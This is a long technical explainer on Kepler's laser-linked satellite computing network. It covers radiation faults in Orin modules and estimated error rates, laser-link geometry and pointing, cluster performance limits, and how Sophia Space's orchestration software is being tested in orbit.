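Small latch-ups are easy to miss because a processor also draws more current when it starts a demanding job. A chip that recovers may still have hidden damage. Martinez, Gaza and colleagues investigated this in *Reliability Impacts of Non-Destructive Single-Event Latch-Ups in Commercial Electronics* by running life tests on commercial parts that had survived latch-up.

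#### A wrong answer with no warning

A missed bit flip can cause more trouble than a crash. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026), a commercial chip in a proton beam ran a program that sorts images into categories. In one batch of 100 images, the first 61 answers matched the reference answers. The other 39 were all "bird", though none of the test images showed a bird.

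Answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds and the operating system logged no error, so an operator who watched only the log and the timing would have thought the computer was healthy. Since the wrong answer stayed the same as the images changed, the fault lay in something the accelerator did not refresh between images. The fault was still present when the batch ended.

### Beam tests of Orin and similar chips

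Engineers test how a chip will fare in orbit by putting it in a particle beam or near a radioactive source, which can deliver years of radiation in minutes or hours. Slater, Rutherford and colleagues (2023), in *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson*, exposed the AGX Orin to protons and to gamma rays from cobalt-60. In their initial results, the module's operating limit was 19 krad. They tested the complete module because some manufacturers sell chips only on finished boards. They expected the main chip to tolerate some radiation but thought the surrounding parts, such as memory and voltage regulators, were likely to be sensitive.

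Behind 4 millimetres of aluminium, a satellite in sun-synchronous orbit receives less than 1 krad a year. Over the five-year design life that Kepler gives in its data sheet for hosted equipment, the total is less than 5 krad, about a quarter of the limit. The accumulated dose therefore shouldn't make the modules fail early, provided that Kepler's shielding is at least that thick and its version of the Orin tolerates at least as much radiation as the one tested.

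A second test supports the same conclusion. Space Daily reports that an Aitech computer built around the AGX Orin Industrial still passed every check after 10 krad. It received that dose in under four minutes, but in orbit the dose would build up slowly, which degrades some voltage regulators more. Space Daily also gives a limit of 20 krad in orbit, but that figure comes from simulations with 5 to 7.5 millimetres of aluminium around the computer.

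Less is public about how often single particles upset an Orin. *Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024) traced crashes of the smaller Orin NX using the chip's own error reports. The team found effects in the CPU, the GPU and the surrounding parts, and says the GPU errors were the first observed in such a test.

The Orin NX has also been tested in a heavy-ion beam at GANIL, an accelerator in France. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight* reports that the chip corrected roughly 80% of the events and that a reboot cleared every latch-up. Futurum takes this as a sign that the module copes well, but the percentage doesn't show how often the other 20% would happen in orbit, which a customer needs to know.

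NASA tested a rival AI accelerator, EdgeCortix's SAKURA-II, with heavy ions at a cyclotron in Texas. Space War reports no destructive effects and few temporary ones. However, the SAKURA-II doesn't run its own operating system, so it can't have the kind of crash that stops a complete computer like the Orin. NASA also tested an older Jetson, the TX2, in a proton beam in 2018, but those results don't apply to the Orin, which is two generations newer.

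An Orin aboard Planet's Pelican-4 satellite ran the aircraft detector in March 2026. This shows that an Orin can work in orbit, but one reported run isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

### How many errors Kepler might see

Google measured radiation error rates in its own data-centre AI chip, the TPU, by firing 67-million-electronvolt protons at the chips. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports that the memory had circuits to detect and repair flipped bits, but still had an average of one unrepairable error per 44 rads, based on 203 such errors. The system crashed about once per 5,000 rads for each chip.

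If an Orin were exactly as sensitive as a TPU, the number of errors in Kepler's cluster over five years would be

N = 40 × 5 × (dose per year) ÷ (dose per error)

At 1,000 rads a year each, the 40 modules together receive 200,000 rads in five years. At one memory error per 44 rads and one crash per 5,000 rads, that would cause about 4,500 memory errors and 40 crashes.

| Dose per module per year | Uncorrectable memory errors in five years | Crashes in five years |
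|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rads | about 4,500 | 40 |
| 100 rads | about 450 | 4 |

The calculation assumes that the modules run all the time and that every rad in orbit does as much harm as a rad from the beam. The upper row is probably too high because part of the dose comes from electrons, which rarely upset a chip. The calculation also leaves out heavy ions, which would raise the rate. The biggest uncertainty is the chip itself, because the Orin uses a different type of memory from the TPU. Its true upset rate could easily be ten times higher or lower.

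Even at the higher dose, most jobs would finish undisturbed. Each module would have a memory error about every 16 days, so a one-hour job on one module would have about a 1 in 385 chance of encountering one. For a one-hour job spread over all 40 modules, the chance would be about 1 in 10. Some of these errors wouldn't affect the result because they would occur in memory the job wasn't using.

Many errors would occur over the South Atlantic, where the belt of trapped protons dips closest to the Earth, and others during solar storms. An operator could avoid some of them by pausing important jobs while the satellites cross that region.

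### Remedies and what they cost

Shielding works well against accumulated dose. Five millimetres of aluminium around a box measuring 20 by 20 by 10 centimetres adds about 2 kilograms and stops most electrons and the slower protons. Protons as fast as those in Google's beam would go straight through it. Geerling asked people who had flown Raspberry Pi computers in space how they coped, and reports in *How much radiation can a Pi handle in space?* that a little metal "only delays the inevitable".

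Error-correcting memory corrects most single-bit flips. The usual scheme stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which is enough to repair one flipped bit or detect two. This requires an eighth more memory and reduces speed somewhat. It protects only data in memory, so it can't correct a bit that flips inside the processor during a calculation. Nvidia advertises this protection for the Industrial version of the AGX Orin, so customers have another reason to ask which model Kepler flies.

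The standard remedy for crashes is a watchdog, a timer that the computer has to reset every few seconds. If the computer hangs, the timer runs out and a separate circuit restarts it. Any running job loses its unsaved progress, so long jobs should save at intervals. A restart can also fail. In another run of the Zynq test, the system didn't recover after a reboot and then repeatedly failed to start in the beam, so the team had to turn off the beam and disconnect the power. Linux is especially vulnerable while it starts, before it has set up the processor's fault handling.

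A watchdog can't detect wrong answers. The computer that answered "bird" 39 times was on schedule throughout and would have kept resetting its timer.

A customer can catch such errors by running the job twice and comparing the results. This doubles the computing, so the terabyte job that took 2 hours 47 minutes at 100 megabytes per second would take more than five and a half hours on the same computer. A third run allows a majority vote but adds the same amount of computing again. If the fault is in a model that stays loaded, both runs give the same wrong answer, so the second run should use another module or a freshly loaded copy of the model.

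For image recognition, a check that takes less computing is to insert a picture with a known answer every few minutes. In the Zynq test, a picture of a dog would have exposed the fault at once. If the model gets a test picture wrong, the customer would reload it and repeat only the images processed since the last correct check. This method would miss a single wrong answer between two checks, so a customer who can't accept that would need to run the job twice.

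#### Moving work to another satellite

If a whole satellite fails, its work has to move to other satellites, which Kepler Communications says its network allows. Losing one of ten satellites removes a tenth of the computing capacity, so the other nine can take over its work only if they can handle about 11% more than their usual load.

The new satellite also needs the customer's data. The relay can copy a terabyte in about an hour at its advertised customer speed, but not from a satellite that has stopped responding. A customer with irreplaceable images should keep a second copy on another satellite or send them to the ground before starting a long job. The program and model are usually much smaller and can be stored on several satellites from the start.

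Failover works best when faults are independent. A solar storm can reach all ten satellites at once, and a software fault that stops one computer may stop the next one that receives the same job. Failover also does not start when a computer gives wrong answers without reporting an error, because the network still counts that node as available.

Kepler hasn't said how the network decides that a node has failed, how long it takes to move a job or whether the job resumes from its last saved point. Its March announcement about the computers doesn't give the number of memory errors, crashes or failed modules in flight. The satellites had been in orbit for two months by then. If the modules had been running throughout, the expected total at the higher dose would be about 150 uncorrectable memory errors and one or two crashes. Kepler's error logs could therefore give a better estimate than the TPU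 test, and a customer could ask for them before signing.

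## Moving data between the satellites by laser

Jobs can move between Kepler's satellites only while the laser links between them work. Most customers also need those links to get data in and results out. Suppose a customer's satellite has to send 50 gigabytes of pictures to the ground through Kepler's network.

### What the customer's satellite needs

The satellite must carry an optical terminal, which is a small telescope with a laser and a light detector behind it. Kepler's relay service brochure (2026) lists two sizes. The larger has a telescope about 80 millimetres wide, weighs 15 kilograms and uses 70 watts. The smaller weighs 3 kilograms and uses 40 watts, but Kepler describes only the larger one as available and already in orbit. The larger terminal weighs more than a satellite from Kepler's early radio network, which Kepler (2024) put at 12 kilograms. An operator can't realistically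 add a terminal after launch, so it has to plan for one when designing the satellite.

The customer then books a connection. Customers can reserve guaranteed capacity up to ten minutes beforehand, and can book ordinary contacts up to 30 days ahead or request the next one available. Continuous connections need at least 30 days' notice. Some services also use radio, though Kepler doesn't give a speed for it.

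Customers who commit before the end of 2026 pay $1.50 per gigabyte if delivery can take more than an hour, $8 for delivery within 15 minutes and $10 for live streaming. The 50-gigabyte file would cost $75, $400 or $500. The smallest commitment on the price list is $150,000, enough for 100 terabytes at the lowest rate.

### When a Kepler satellite is within reach

Jonathan's Space Report (2026), an independent record of launches, lists all ten of Kepler's "Aether" satellites on a rocket that flew to one sun-synchronous orbit, so they form a single ring. One of them, Aether-4, had a mean height of 610.8 kilometres on 25 May 2026, according to its *Spacecraft information* page on the astronomy site In-The-Sky.org. If n satellites are evenly spaced, the straight-line distance between neighbours is

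s = 2 r sin(180° / n)

Here r is the distance from the Earth's centre, about 6,982 kilometres. Ten satellites would be 4,320 kilometres apart and nine would be 4,780.

At this height, the Earth blocks the view between two satellites more than about 5,700 kilometres apart. Satellites two places apart are 8,200 kilometres from each other, so each one can link only to the satellite directly ahead and the one directly behind.

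If one satellite fails, the ring becomes a chain, and data passing between the two satellites on either side of the gap has to travel over all eight remaining links. A second failure could cut the chain in two. Kepler could close the gap by moving the remaining satellites. With nine, the beams would still pass 190 kilometres above the ground at their lowest point, but with eight they would dip to about 80 kilometres, into the upper atmosphere. This may be why Kepler's 2025 plan was for nine satellites and a spare.

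The spacing was probably still uneven in May. The *Spacecraft information* page for Aether-7 gives a mean height of 616.6 kilometres on the same day and an orbit about 7 seconds longer than Aether-4's. Aether-7 would therefore fall about 50 kilometres further behind Aether-4 with each orbit, or 800 kilometres a day, so at least one of the two was probably still moving into position.

The ring's shape also determines which customers can reach it. A customer 500 kilometres up can link to a Kepler satellite as far as 4,900 kilometres away if the beam must stay at least 100 kilometres above the ground. With ten evenly spaced satellites in the ring, a customer would always have one within reach while it is less than about 38 degrees from the ring's plane, measured from the Earth's centre. That zone covers 62% of all positions at that height. A customer in the same dawn-dusk plane could always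 connect, but one whose orbit crosses the ring at right angles could be sure of a connection only 43% of the time, near the two crossing points.

Kepler's relay brochure advertises 95% availability anywhere in low Earth orbit above 400 kilometres, from "two near-orthogonal planes" of satellites, but its brochure for American customers presents coverage of over 95% as a goal for later tranches. The geometry supports the American brochure, because a second ring of ten satellites at right angles to the first would raise coverage from 62% to about 95%. Until the second ring is in place, customers should ask how often their own orbit brings them within range of a relay satellite.

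### How two terminals find each other

Once the two satellites are in range, their terminals have to locate each other. In BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026), Kepler's chief executive, Mina Mitry, compared this to keeping a laser on a baseball-sized target 6,500 kilometres away while travelling at 7.5 kilometres per second.

A baseball, at roughly 74 millimetres wide, is about the size of the target. *TESAT SCOT80*, a page by the German space agency DLR, lists an 80-millimetre telescope for the terminal that Kepler flew on its test satellites. But the laser doesn't have to be accurate to the width of a ball, because its beam spreads out on the way.

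The Space Development Agency's *Optical Communications Terminal (OCT) Standard Version 3.2.0* (2025) requires a beam at least 15 microradians wide. (A metre seen from 1,000 kilometres away spans one microradian.) After 6,500 kilometres, a beam of that width is 98 metres across, about 1,300 times the width of the ball. The terminal only has to keep the ball inside the beam. An 80-millimetre telescope couldn't produce a much narrower beam, because infrared light of this wavelength spreads by about 20 microradians after passing through an opening that size.

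Most of the light misses the receiving telescope. The standard requires a terminal to be able to send at least 2.5 watts and to deliver at least 25 microwatts per square metre at 5,500 kilometres. At that minimum intensity, an 80-millimetre telescope would collect about an eighth of a microwatt.

The distance in the comparison is also longer than any link round the ring could be, because the Earth blocks links beyond 5,700 kilometres. University of Toronto's *U of T space company launches largest Canadian satellite fleet* also mentions links between satellites up to 6,500 kilometres apart. That may be a limit for links to higher satellites, since TESAT, which makes the terminal, gives its range as 8,000 kilometres. The beam would be about 65 metres wide when it reached a neighbouring satellite in the ring.

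The satellite's body cannot be pointed nearly accurately enough to aim a 65-metre beam. Kepler Communications lists a pointing error of up to 0.04 degrees (698 microradians) in its data sheet for hosted equipment, enough to miss the neighbouring satellite by 3 kilometres. The satellite can measure its direction more accurately than it can control it, to within 0.005 degrees. If the terminal corrects for the measured error, it could still miss by about 380 metres, or six times the width of the beam, so it has to search for the other satellite.

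The two terminals can't talk to each other during the search. Controllers give both of them a start time beforehand, together with the other satellite's expected path, and the search follows a fixed sequence:

1. The lead terminal sweeps its beam outwards in a spiral over the area where the other should be. The other watches for a flash and turns towards it.
2. They swap roles, and the second terminal sweeps a smaller area.
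3. Both repeat this over smaller and smaller areas until each has a steady view of the other's light.
4. Data starts to flow.

The time for one spiral is

T = π t (C / c)²

C is the radius of the search area, c is the gap between turns of the spiral, both measured as angles, and t is the time the beam spends on each spot. With turns 15 microradians apart, a terminal would have to check about 6,800 spots to cover an error of 0.04 degrees, but only about 106 to cover 0.005 degrees. The standard allows 100 seconds for the whole process. If it fails, both terminals try again at a time set in advance.

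Each terminal must constantly correct its aim to hold the link. Typically, a motorised mount follows the other satellite's slow movement while a small, fast mirror cancels vibration, and both use the incoming beam as a guide. The terminal has to point its outgoing beam about 31 microradians ahead of the incoming one, roughly twice the outgoing beam's width, because light takes 14 milliseconds to reach the neighbour and each satellite moves about 110 metres along a curved path in that time.

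Sunlight can also swamp the detector. The standard doesn't require normal performance when the Sun or Moon is within 30 degrees of the terminal's pointing direction. The dawn-dusk orbit helps because the Sun stays well to one side of the ring, far from the line between neighbouring satellites. Links to customers can point in any direction, so some will run into this limit.

### From the customer to the ground

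Once the link is established, the 50-gigabyte file starts to move. Kepler's relay brochure lists a speed of up to 2.5 gigabits per second, but the data sheet for hosted equipment lists 2.2. The standard probably explains the difference. Each block needs a header and other overhead, so a laser that sends 2.5 gigabits per second carries at most 2.22 gigabits per second of the customer's data.

That figure assumes error correction is off. If the signal is weak, the terminals can add extra bits that let the receiver repair damaged data, which lowers the useful speed to between 1.17 and 1.91 gigabits per second. The file takes three minutes at the highest speed and nearly six at the lowest, so a customer should ask what speed Kepler guarantees as well as the maximum.

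The satellites route data as the internet does. They split it into packets, label each with a destination and pass it on from one satellite to the next. If the nearest usable ground station is on the opposite side of the ring, each packet has to cross five links between Kepler satellites. The standard allows each terminal up to 15 milliseconds to send a packet and 15 to receive one, so the longest normal route would take about 305 milliseconds:

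| Part of the route | Light travel | Terminals, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to Kepler, 4,900 km | 16 ms | 30 ms |
| Five links round the ring, 4,320 km each | 72 ms | 150 ms |
| Satellite to ground, 2,000 km | 7 ms | 30 ms |

Kepler's promise of less than 750 milliseconds therefore looks realistic. Even with one satellite missing and eight links to cross, the total would be about 440 milliseconds, which leaves some time for routing and resending lost packets. But the 750 milliseconds applies to each packet, so the end of the file still arrives three minutes after the beginning. The figure also excludes the search and any wait for a Kepler satellite to come within reach.

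The final link, from satellite to ground, depends on the weather. Thick cloud blocks a laser, and turbulent air makes it flicker even under a clear sky. The terminals can resend data lost in short interruptions, but when cloud blocks the link, the network needs another ground station. If each station were cloudy 40% of the time and their weather were unrelated, two would both be cloudy 16% of the time, and all three of a group of three about 6%. Kepler Communications has tested links with more than ten optical ground stations on several continents, but those tests don't show how many are available for regular service.

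The satellites can also send data down by radio, which gets through cloud. At 500 megabits per second, the speed assumed earlier for an ordinary ground station, the file would take 13 minutes. Data arriving by laser at 2.2 gigabits per second would accumulate on the satellite until the sky cleared or another route opened.

Kepler's data sheet doesn't make clear whether its figure of more than 20 terabytes of downlink a day is for each satellite or the whole network. The figure appears in a list of what one hosted customer gets and is close to a single link's daily limit of 24 terabytes, so it may describe one satellite with a nearly constant route to the ground. In that case, ten satellites could send down over 200 terabytes a day if there were enough ground stations. If 20 terabytes is the network total, each satellite's share is only 2 terabytes a day, or about two hours of sending at full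 speed.

### One standard for different makers

The Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the US Space Force, is building a military network of satellites in low Earth orbit and buys them from several companies. Its standard for laser terminals ensures that terminals from different makers can connect. The standard sets the two laser wavelengths, the search sequence and the layout of the data. One terminal sends at 1,537 nanometres and receives at 1,553, while the other does the reverse.

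The link carries Ethernet, the format used in ordinary office networks, so the computers at each end don't need special software. The standard doesn't cover how the terminal attaches to the satellite or how controllers send it commands, so the customer's engineers still have to work out both.

The main benefit of the Space Development Agency (SDA) standard for Kepler's customers is that they don't have to buy a terminal from Kepler. Satellites built for the US military could also use the network. But an "SDA-compatible" label doesn't guarantee that two terminals will work together, because the standard has several versions. Version 3.2.0 guarantees this only for terminals whose version numbers start with the same digit, though the agency's website describes versions 3.2.0 and 4.0.0 as backward compatible with earlier ones. Kepler's test satellites used version 2.1.2. A customer should find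 out which version the current satellites use, and test its own terminal on the ground against the model they carry.

Kepler has tested three kinds of link:

- **Between satellites.** Two test satellites launched in November 2023 first linked in June 2024, and by the end of that month Kepler had announced that they had exchanged more than a terabyte. Spicer and Lau (2025), in *Results of SDA-standard-compatible optical inter-satellite link testing*, report links over thousands of kilometres that lasted several hours. They used the Moon to calibrate the terminals' aim, and were still shortening the time needed to connect.
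- **To an aircraft.** In September 2025 General Atomics (2025), an American defence company, announced that its own terminal on an aircraft had locked on to a Kepler satellite and exchanged data in both directions. This was a test of the standard as well, because different companies had built the two terminals.
- **To the ground.** Kepler linked to the Cailabs station in May 2025 and has since added the other stations.

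These tests show that the links work and can last for hours, but not how often they fail or how much data they carry on an average day. In August Kepler also reported "cross-plane optical tracking", in which terminals on satellites in different orbits track each other. Most customers will need this, and it is harder than linking neighbours in the same orbit because the direction and distance between the satellites change quickly.

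### How far ten satellites work as one cluster

*Kepler Commissions First NVIDIA-Powered "Cloud Infrastructure" Across Optical Constellation* (donmcgee, 2026), an article for the trade site SmallSat News, describes the ten satellites as a "decentralized compute cluster" in which jobs can spread across the constellation. How well this works depends on how much the parts of a job have to communicate.

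In a data centre, an H100 GPU can send data to other GPUs in the same server at 450 gigabytes per second, about 1,600 times the speed of a Kepler link. Connections between servers often run at 400 gigabits per second for each GPU, which is still 180 times the speed of a Kepler link. On a Kepler satellite, four modules also share each link.

The low speed of the laser links would slow down training across the satellites. Suppose each of the ten satellites trains its own copy of a model with a billion parameters, and the satellites then average their updates. At two bytes per parameter, each update is 2 gigabytes and takes about 7 seconds to send to a neighbour. An efficient way to average all ten is to pass pieces of them round the ring. Each satellite then sends 3.6 gigabytes in total, which takes about 14 seconds, including delays along the way.

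If the satellites combined their copies of the model after every second of computing, they would spend over 90% of their time waiting. Combining them once an hour would reduce that to 0.4%, but the copies would diverge during the hour, which might make the combined model less accurate.

A language model split between two satellites is limited by delay rather than data rate. Suppose one satellite holds the first half of the model and its neighbour holds the second. For each token, the first satellite must send its intermediate results, perhaps 16 kilobytes, to the second. Transmitting them takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, but light needs 16 milliseconds to cross 4,800 kilometres, roughly the distance between neighbours in a nine-satellite ring. The terminals can add another 30 milliseconds.

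The second satellite must send the finished token back before the first can start on the next one, so each token may spend 92 milliseconds in transit. The fastest Orin would take about 170 milliseconds to compute each token of a 70-billion-parameter model, so the split would slow it from six tokens per second to about four. That speed is usable, but splitting the model has little benefit if it fits on one satellite's four modules.

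GPUs in the same server often divide a model more finely, with each GPU doing part of every layer, and have to exchange results about twice per layer. A model with 80 layers would need about 160 exchanges for each token. Between satellites, the light's travel time alone would total 2.6 seconds per token, and the terminals' delays could bring that to more than 7 seconds. A laser with a higher data rate wouldn't shorten the travel time, because the distance stays the same.

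Jobs made of independent pieces are much easier to split. If a camera on a Kepler satellite has collected a terabyte of images, the satellite can keep some and pass the rest to its neighbours, which process them and send back only short lists of detections. If each satellite processes 100 megabytes per second, one working alone would need 2 hours 47 minutes. Its two laser links can carry a combined 550 megabytes per second, enough to supply five or six other satellites. Together they would finish in about 26 minutes if no other customer were using the links or the processors.

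Kepler's satellites therefore work as a cluster for sorting images, running many separate copies of a model, or assigning each customer an idle computer. They can't combine their 40 processors into one large GPU. A job whose parts communicate constantly can make good use of only one satellite, with its four modules.

### Faster links in 2028

Kepler's next satellites should have links of up to 100 gigabits per second. Two gigabytes of updates would then reach a neighbour in 0.16 seconds, and ten satellites could average their updates in about a second, most of which would be delay. The split language model would run hardly any faster. In August, Kepler gave 100 gigabits per second as the speed of the new terminals, but its American brochure lists that figure as "network throughput". If that is the total for the whole network, customers would gain much less.

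The new links will also work with older terminals, according to Satellite Evolution, so customers shouldn't have to replace theirs. An old terminal would presumably connect at its old speed.

The European Space Agency is paying Kepler to test links between terminals from different makers. The agency's HydRON project (High-throughput Optical Network) aims to connect satellites in several kinds of orbit with each other and with the ground. In April, Kepler, which already led one part of the project, announced an €18.6 million contract for another (Kepler, 2026). Kepler will build one satellite carrying terminals from three European suppliers, TESAT, Mbryonics and Astrolight, to test whether they work together.

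Europe is developing its own link standards, and Ladurantaye reports that Kepler's next terminals will support them too. The SmallSat News article lists the current satellites as already compatible with a European standard, ESTOL. Customers who depend on the current satellites' ESTOL compatibility should confirm it.

Kepler first planned to launch the second tranche in early 2028, but its largest announced booking, for ten satellites of about 400 kilograms each on a SpaceX Falcon 9, is for the middle of that year. It has also chosen Rocket Lab's Neutron for a separate launch, no earlier than 2028.

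Reports differ on how many satellites Kepler plans to launch in 2028. Tech Newsday's *Canadian startup Kepler launches commercially operational optical satellites*, on the January launch, mentions another ten. By the end of November, when Kepler had just raised more money, Mitry told Ladurantaye that roughly 30 would go up in 2028, on several Falcon 9s and the Rocket Lab flight. The plan has probably grown, since the mid-2028 booking alone accounts for ten. Those ten would be enough for the second ring that Kepler needs to reach about 95% coverage, if it places them at right angles to the first ring.

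## Loading and testing software in orbit: the Sophia Space trial

Kepler's lasers can carry a job from one satellite to another, but software has to choose where the job runs and detect when it fails. Sophia Space has written software to do this and is testing it on Kepler's satellites.

### Why Sophia needed someone else's satellites

Sophia Space started in Pasadena, California, in 2023 and grew out of the startup accelerator Mandala Space Ventures. Much of its technology came from a $100 million research project on beaming solar power from orbit. According to Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech*, chief executive Rob DeMillo recalls that the plan was mathematically sound but uneconomical. Leon Alkalai then suggested putting a server on the solar panels instead.

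Co-founder Alkalai is a former fellow of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Datatechvibe's *Orbital Data Centres Near-Future Reality as Sophia Space Raises Funding*. Co-founder DeMillo also worked there. Brian Monnin, who leads the company's growth, previously worked at Intel and Microsoft, then at two Seattle startups, according to GeekWire.

In February 2026 Sophia raised $10 million from a group led by Alpha Funds, KDDI Green Partners Fund and Unlock Venture Partners, bringing its total to $13.5 million. The company planned to spend the new money on building its first two TILE modules and testing them on the ground. Its later financing plan works out at about $30 million per satellite, so the money it had raised by February could not also have paid for a satellite network.

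Sophia therefore planned to fly its software in 2026 and its hardware later. Renting computers already in orbit was the quickest way to do that and lowered the risk. Engineers can correct a software fault on Kepler's satellites by uploading a new version, but the same fault on Sophia's first satellite could spoil the whole mission.

The software is called SOOS, the Sophia Orbital Operating System. Aerospace America's *No Fans Needed* describes how it would manage a large array of tiles. SOOS would schedule programs, install firmware upgrades and security patches, and monitor each tile's temperature and workload. If debris or a fault knocked out a tile, SOOS would move its work to other tiles, and the array would run more slowly until a replacement arrived. SOOS would have to do all this without human help because no technician could visit the array.

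### What the companies agreed in April

Payload reported that, under the agreement of 13 April, Sophia would upload SOOS to Kepler's network by the end of the year and keep it in an isolated container. A container is a software package that runs apart from the other programs on the same computer. DeMillo said the aim was to show that Sophia's satellites and other companies' satellites could share computing in orbit. If the trial went well, Kepler could give Sophia a larger place on its network.

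According to some reports, the planned test would use six GPUs on two spacecraft. Payload's account of the agreement doesn't include the number of processors. If Sophia divided the six evenly, it would use three of the four modules on each satellite.

Other coverage gave the impression that Sophia was sending hardware into orbit. SpaceNews' *Sophia and Kepler to marry orbital compute with optical links* (2026) reported that Sophia would start putting "edge compute nodes" on Kepler satellites in late 2026. Norris wrote in *Sophia To Collaborate With Kepler On Orbital Demonstration* that the startup would demonstrate both software and hardware. The companies encouraged this reading by promising in their announcement to validate "software and hardware integration in orbit".

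The trial can only have involved software. Kepler Communications announced in January that its ten satellites had launched with their computers on board. Nobody could add a Sophia computer to them afterwards, and Kepler's next satellites won't fly until 2028. According to EconoTimes, the companies said in April that they would explore putting data-centre nodes on *future* Kepler satellites. The "nodes" of 2026 must therefore be Kepler's own computers running Sophia's software, and the "hardware integration" must mean getting the two to work together.

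The container also limits what Sophia can test. A container normally relies on the host computer's kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. SOOS is therefore probably running as an application on Kepler's operating system, despite its name. It can start, monitor and move jobs. It probably can't update a module's firmware or cut power to a faulty processor, though it will have to do both on Sophia's own tiles.

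### The procedure, step by step

Sophia and Kepler have documented little about how they work. Sophia planned to use an isolated container and says it has installed its software on several satellites. Kepler says its platform keeps customers separate, spreads jobs across satellites and moves work away from a failed one. The trade-press writer donmcgee calls the platform "cloud-native", a term that usually implies containers. The rest of the procedure has to be inferred from what other operators do and how cluster software generally works.

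#### Testing and packaging on the ground

The first step is to run the software on a copy of the satellite's computer. Microsoft's *Any developer can be a space developer* describes a kit with a "virtual test harness" for trying a program on the ground against the same host software the spacecraft runs. For a job that spans satellites, engineers need at least two such copies, with an artificial delay between them. On Kepler's ring, a message to a neighbouring satellite takes up to about 44 milliseconds, so a reply can take 89. The engineers should also cut the connection on purpose, fill up the memory and kill programs halfway through.

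Tests on a ground copy can be misleading if it differs even slightly from the satellite. If Kepler updated a driver in orbit but not on the ground, for instance, a program could pass every test and then fail the first time it starts in space. Comparing the software versions on the satellite and the ground copy would catch this before the upload.

The engineers then put the program, its model and its supporting files into a container. DPhi Space, which runs customers' software on an orbiting computer called Clustergate-2, uses containers because they start quickly, keep applications from interfering with each other and can move between the computer's processors. The most common mistake is to leave out something the program needs. On the ground, the program can download a missing file without anyone noticing, but in orbit it stops with an error. Engineers can catch this by running the finished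 container on a machine with no internet connection.

They also have to build it for Arm processors, which Jetson modules use. Most office computers use another design, and a container made for one won't normally start on the other.

#### Uploading

A container with Nvidia's AI software can be several gigabytes. Radio links to a satellite are often much slower than links from it, since operators mostly send up short commands. Uploading a 5-gigabyte container at 1 megabit per second would take about 11 hours of contact, or 67 ten-minute passes. A laser link at 2.2 gigabits per second would take 18 seconds. Customers may want to ask Kepler which link it uses to upload new programs.

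Containers are built in layers, so if the satellite already has the operating files and AI libraries, engineers need to send only the layer that has changed. A 50-megabyte layer would take under seven minutes to upload, even at 1 megabit per second. Customers of DPhi Space can also send the recipe for a container and build it on the satellite. This saves transmission time, but a build that fails in orbit is harder to repair.

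The main danger is a damaged or incomplete file. Before the upload, the engineers calculate a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The satellite calculates the hash again when the file arrives. If the two hashes differ, the operator resends the damaged part. A digital signature separately verifies that the file came from the customer.

#### Starting on one satellite

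The operator should first start the software on a single module, with a small job whose answer is known. If the software runs out of memory, the operating system kills it and records why. It is harder to notice when the program can't find the GPU and uses the ordinary processor instead, because the answers are still correct. They may take many times longer, though, so the operator has to check both the result and the running time against the ground test.

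Customers may have few ways to investigate a crash. On Clustergate-2, a program reads its input from and writes its output to one shared directory, and customers can't log in to the container to run commands. Under similar rules on Kepler's satellites, a customer would see only what the program had saved. The program should therefore record each step as it runs, because a crash would leave nothing to examine if it recorded results only at the end.

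If the whole module stops responding, a watchdog outside it has to restart it. Zephyr Project's *Space Flight Heritage Aethero NxN Edge Computing Module with Zephyr-controlled payload* describes an Orin NX computer that the American company Aethero put in orbit with separate small controllers to manage it. The controllers run much simpler software than the Orin's Linux system, so they can keep working when that system fails. Kepler's satellites presumably have something similar.

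#### Adding a second satellite

Once the first copy works, the operator starts another on a second satellite and configures each to find the other. The copies exchange digital certificates to prove their identities, then regular short messages, called heartbeats, to show that they are still running.

This can fail even when both copies are healthy. A satellite whose clock is badly wrong may reject the other's certificate as expired or not yet valid. The two software versions may also be incompatible. In either case the operator sees two clusters with one member each instead of one cluster with two.

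The software can then assign each job to a module with enough free memory and a safe temperature. It should also account for where the data is stored. Moving 50 gigabytes of images to an idle satellite takes at least three minutes, so a job that needs only two minutes of computing should wait for the satellite that holds them. If the scheduler doesn't account for this, processors sit idle while the laser link is full, and jobs finish late.

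#### Losing the link

If the laser link between the two satellites fails, each stops receiving the other's heartbeat signal. Neither can distinguish a broken link from a failure of the other satellite.

Waiting helps software distinguish a temporarily lost link from a failed satellite. The terminals have up to 100 seconds to reconnect, so software that gives up after ten seconds would restart many jobs needlessly. Waiting two minutes avoids most of these restarts but loses two minutes whenever a satellite has failed. Kepler's ring may also allow data to travel the long way round, over nine links, which takes about 400 milliseconds instead of 44. Software tuned for the direct link could treat those slower replies as missing.

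If there is no other route, each satellite may treat the other as failed and take over its jobs. Engineers call this a split brain. For sorting images, it only duplicates work, because both satellites produce the same list of ships. It is more serious if the job controls a camera or updates a shared record, since the two copies of the job can then contradict each other.

The usual protection is a majority vote. A satellite may take over jobs only if it can reach more than half of the cluster's members, counting itself. In a cluster of *n* members, a majority is

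m = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. With three members, a majority is two, so if one is cut off, the other two continue and it pauses. With two members, a majority is also two, so both must stop when the link between them fails. A trial on two satellites therefore needs a third voter, which could be a small program on another Kepler satellite or on the ground. Without one, a link failure means either stopping all work or risking duplicates.

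The operator would see the heartbeats stop and then see ownership of jobs move between satellites. After the link returns, every job should have exactly one owner. Two results for the same job, or none, would mean the recovery had failed.

#### Updating and going back

A careful operator updates one satellite at a time and leaves the old version on board. The operator then has a fixed period, perhaps 15 minutes, to confirm that the new version works and can still receive commands. Without confirmation in that time, the satellite returns to the old version by itself. The automatic return matters most when the update breaks communication, because the operator then cannot command the satellite to go back.

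For a while the two satellites run different software versions, which must be compatible. Going back to the old version can also fail if the new one has already saved records in a format the old one can't read, even though the old program starts normally. Keeping a copy of the records from before the update avoids this.

In the Kepler trial, a bad version of SOOS should do limited harm, because Kepler's own software can delete the container. On a Sophia satellite, SOOS would have no other company's system underneath it, so updating it safely would be harder.

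### Keeping customers apart

Satellites used to serve one client each, but some now run software for several. *SpaceOS*, OCaml's description of an operating system for such satellites, treats the resulting security problems as central.

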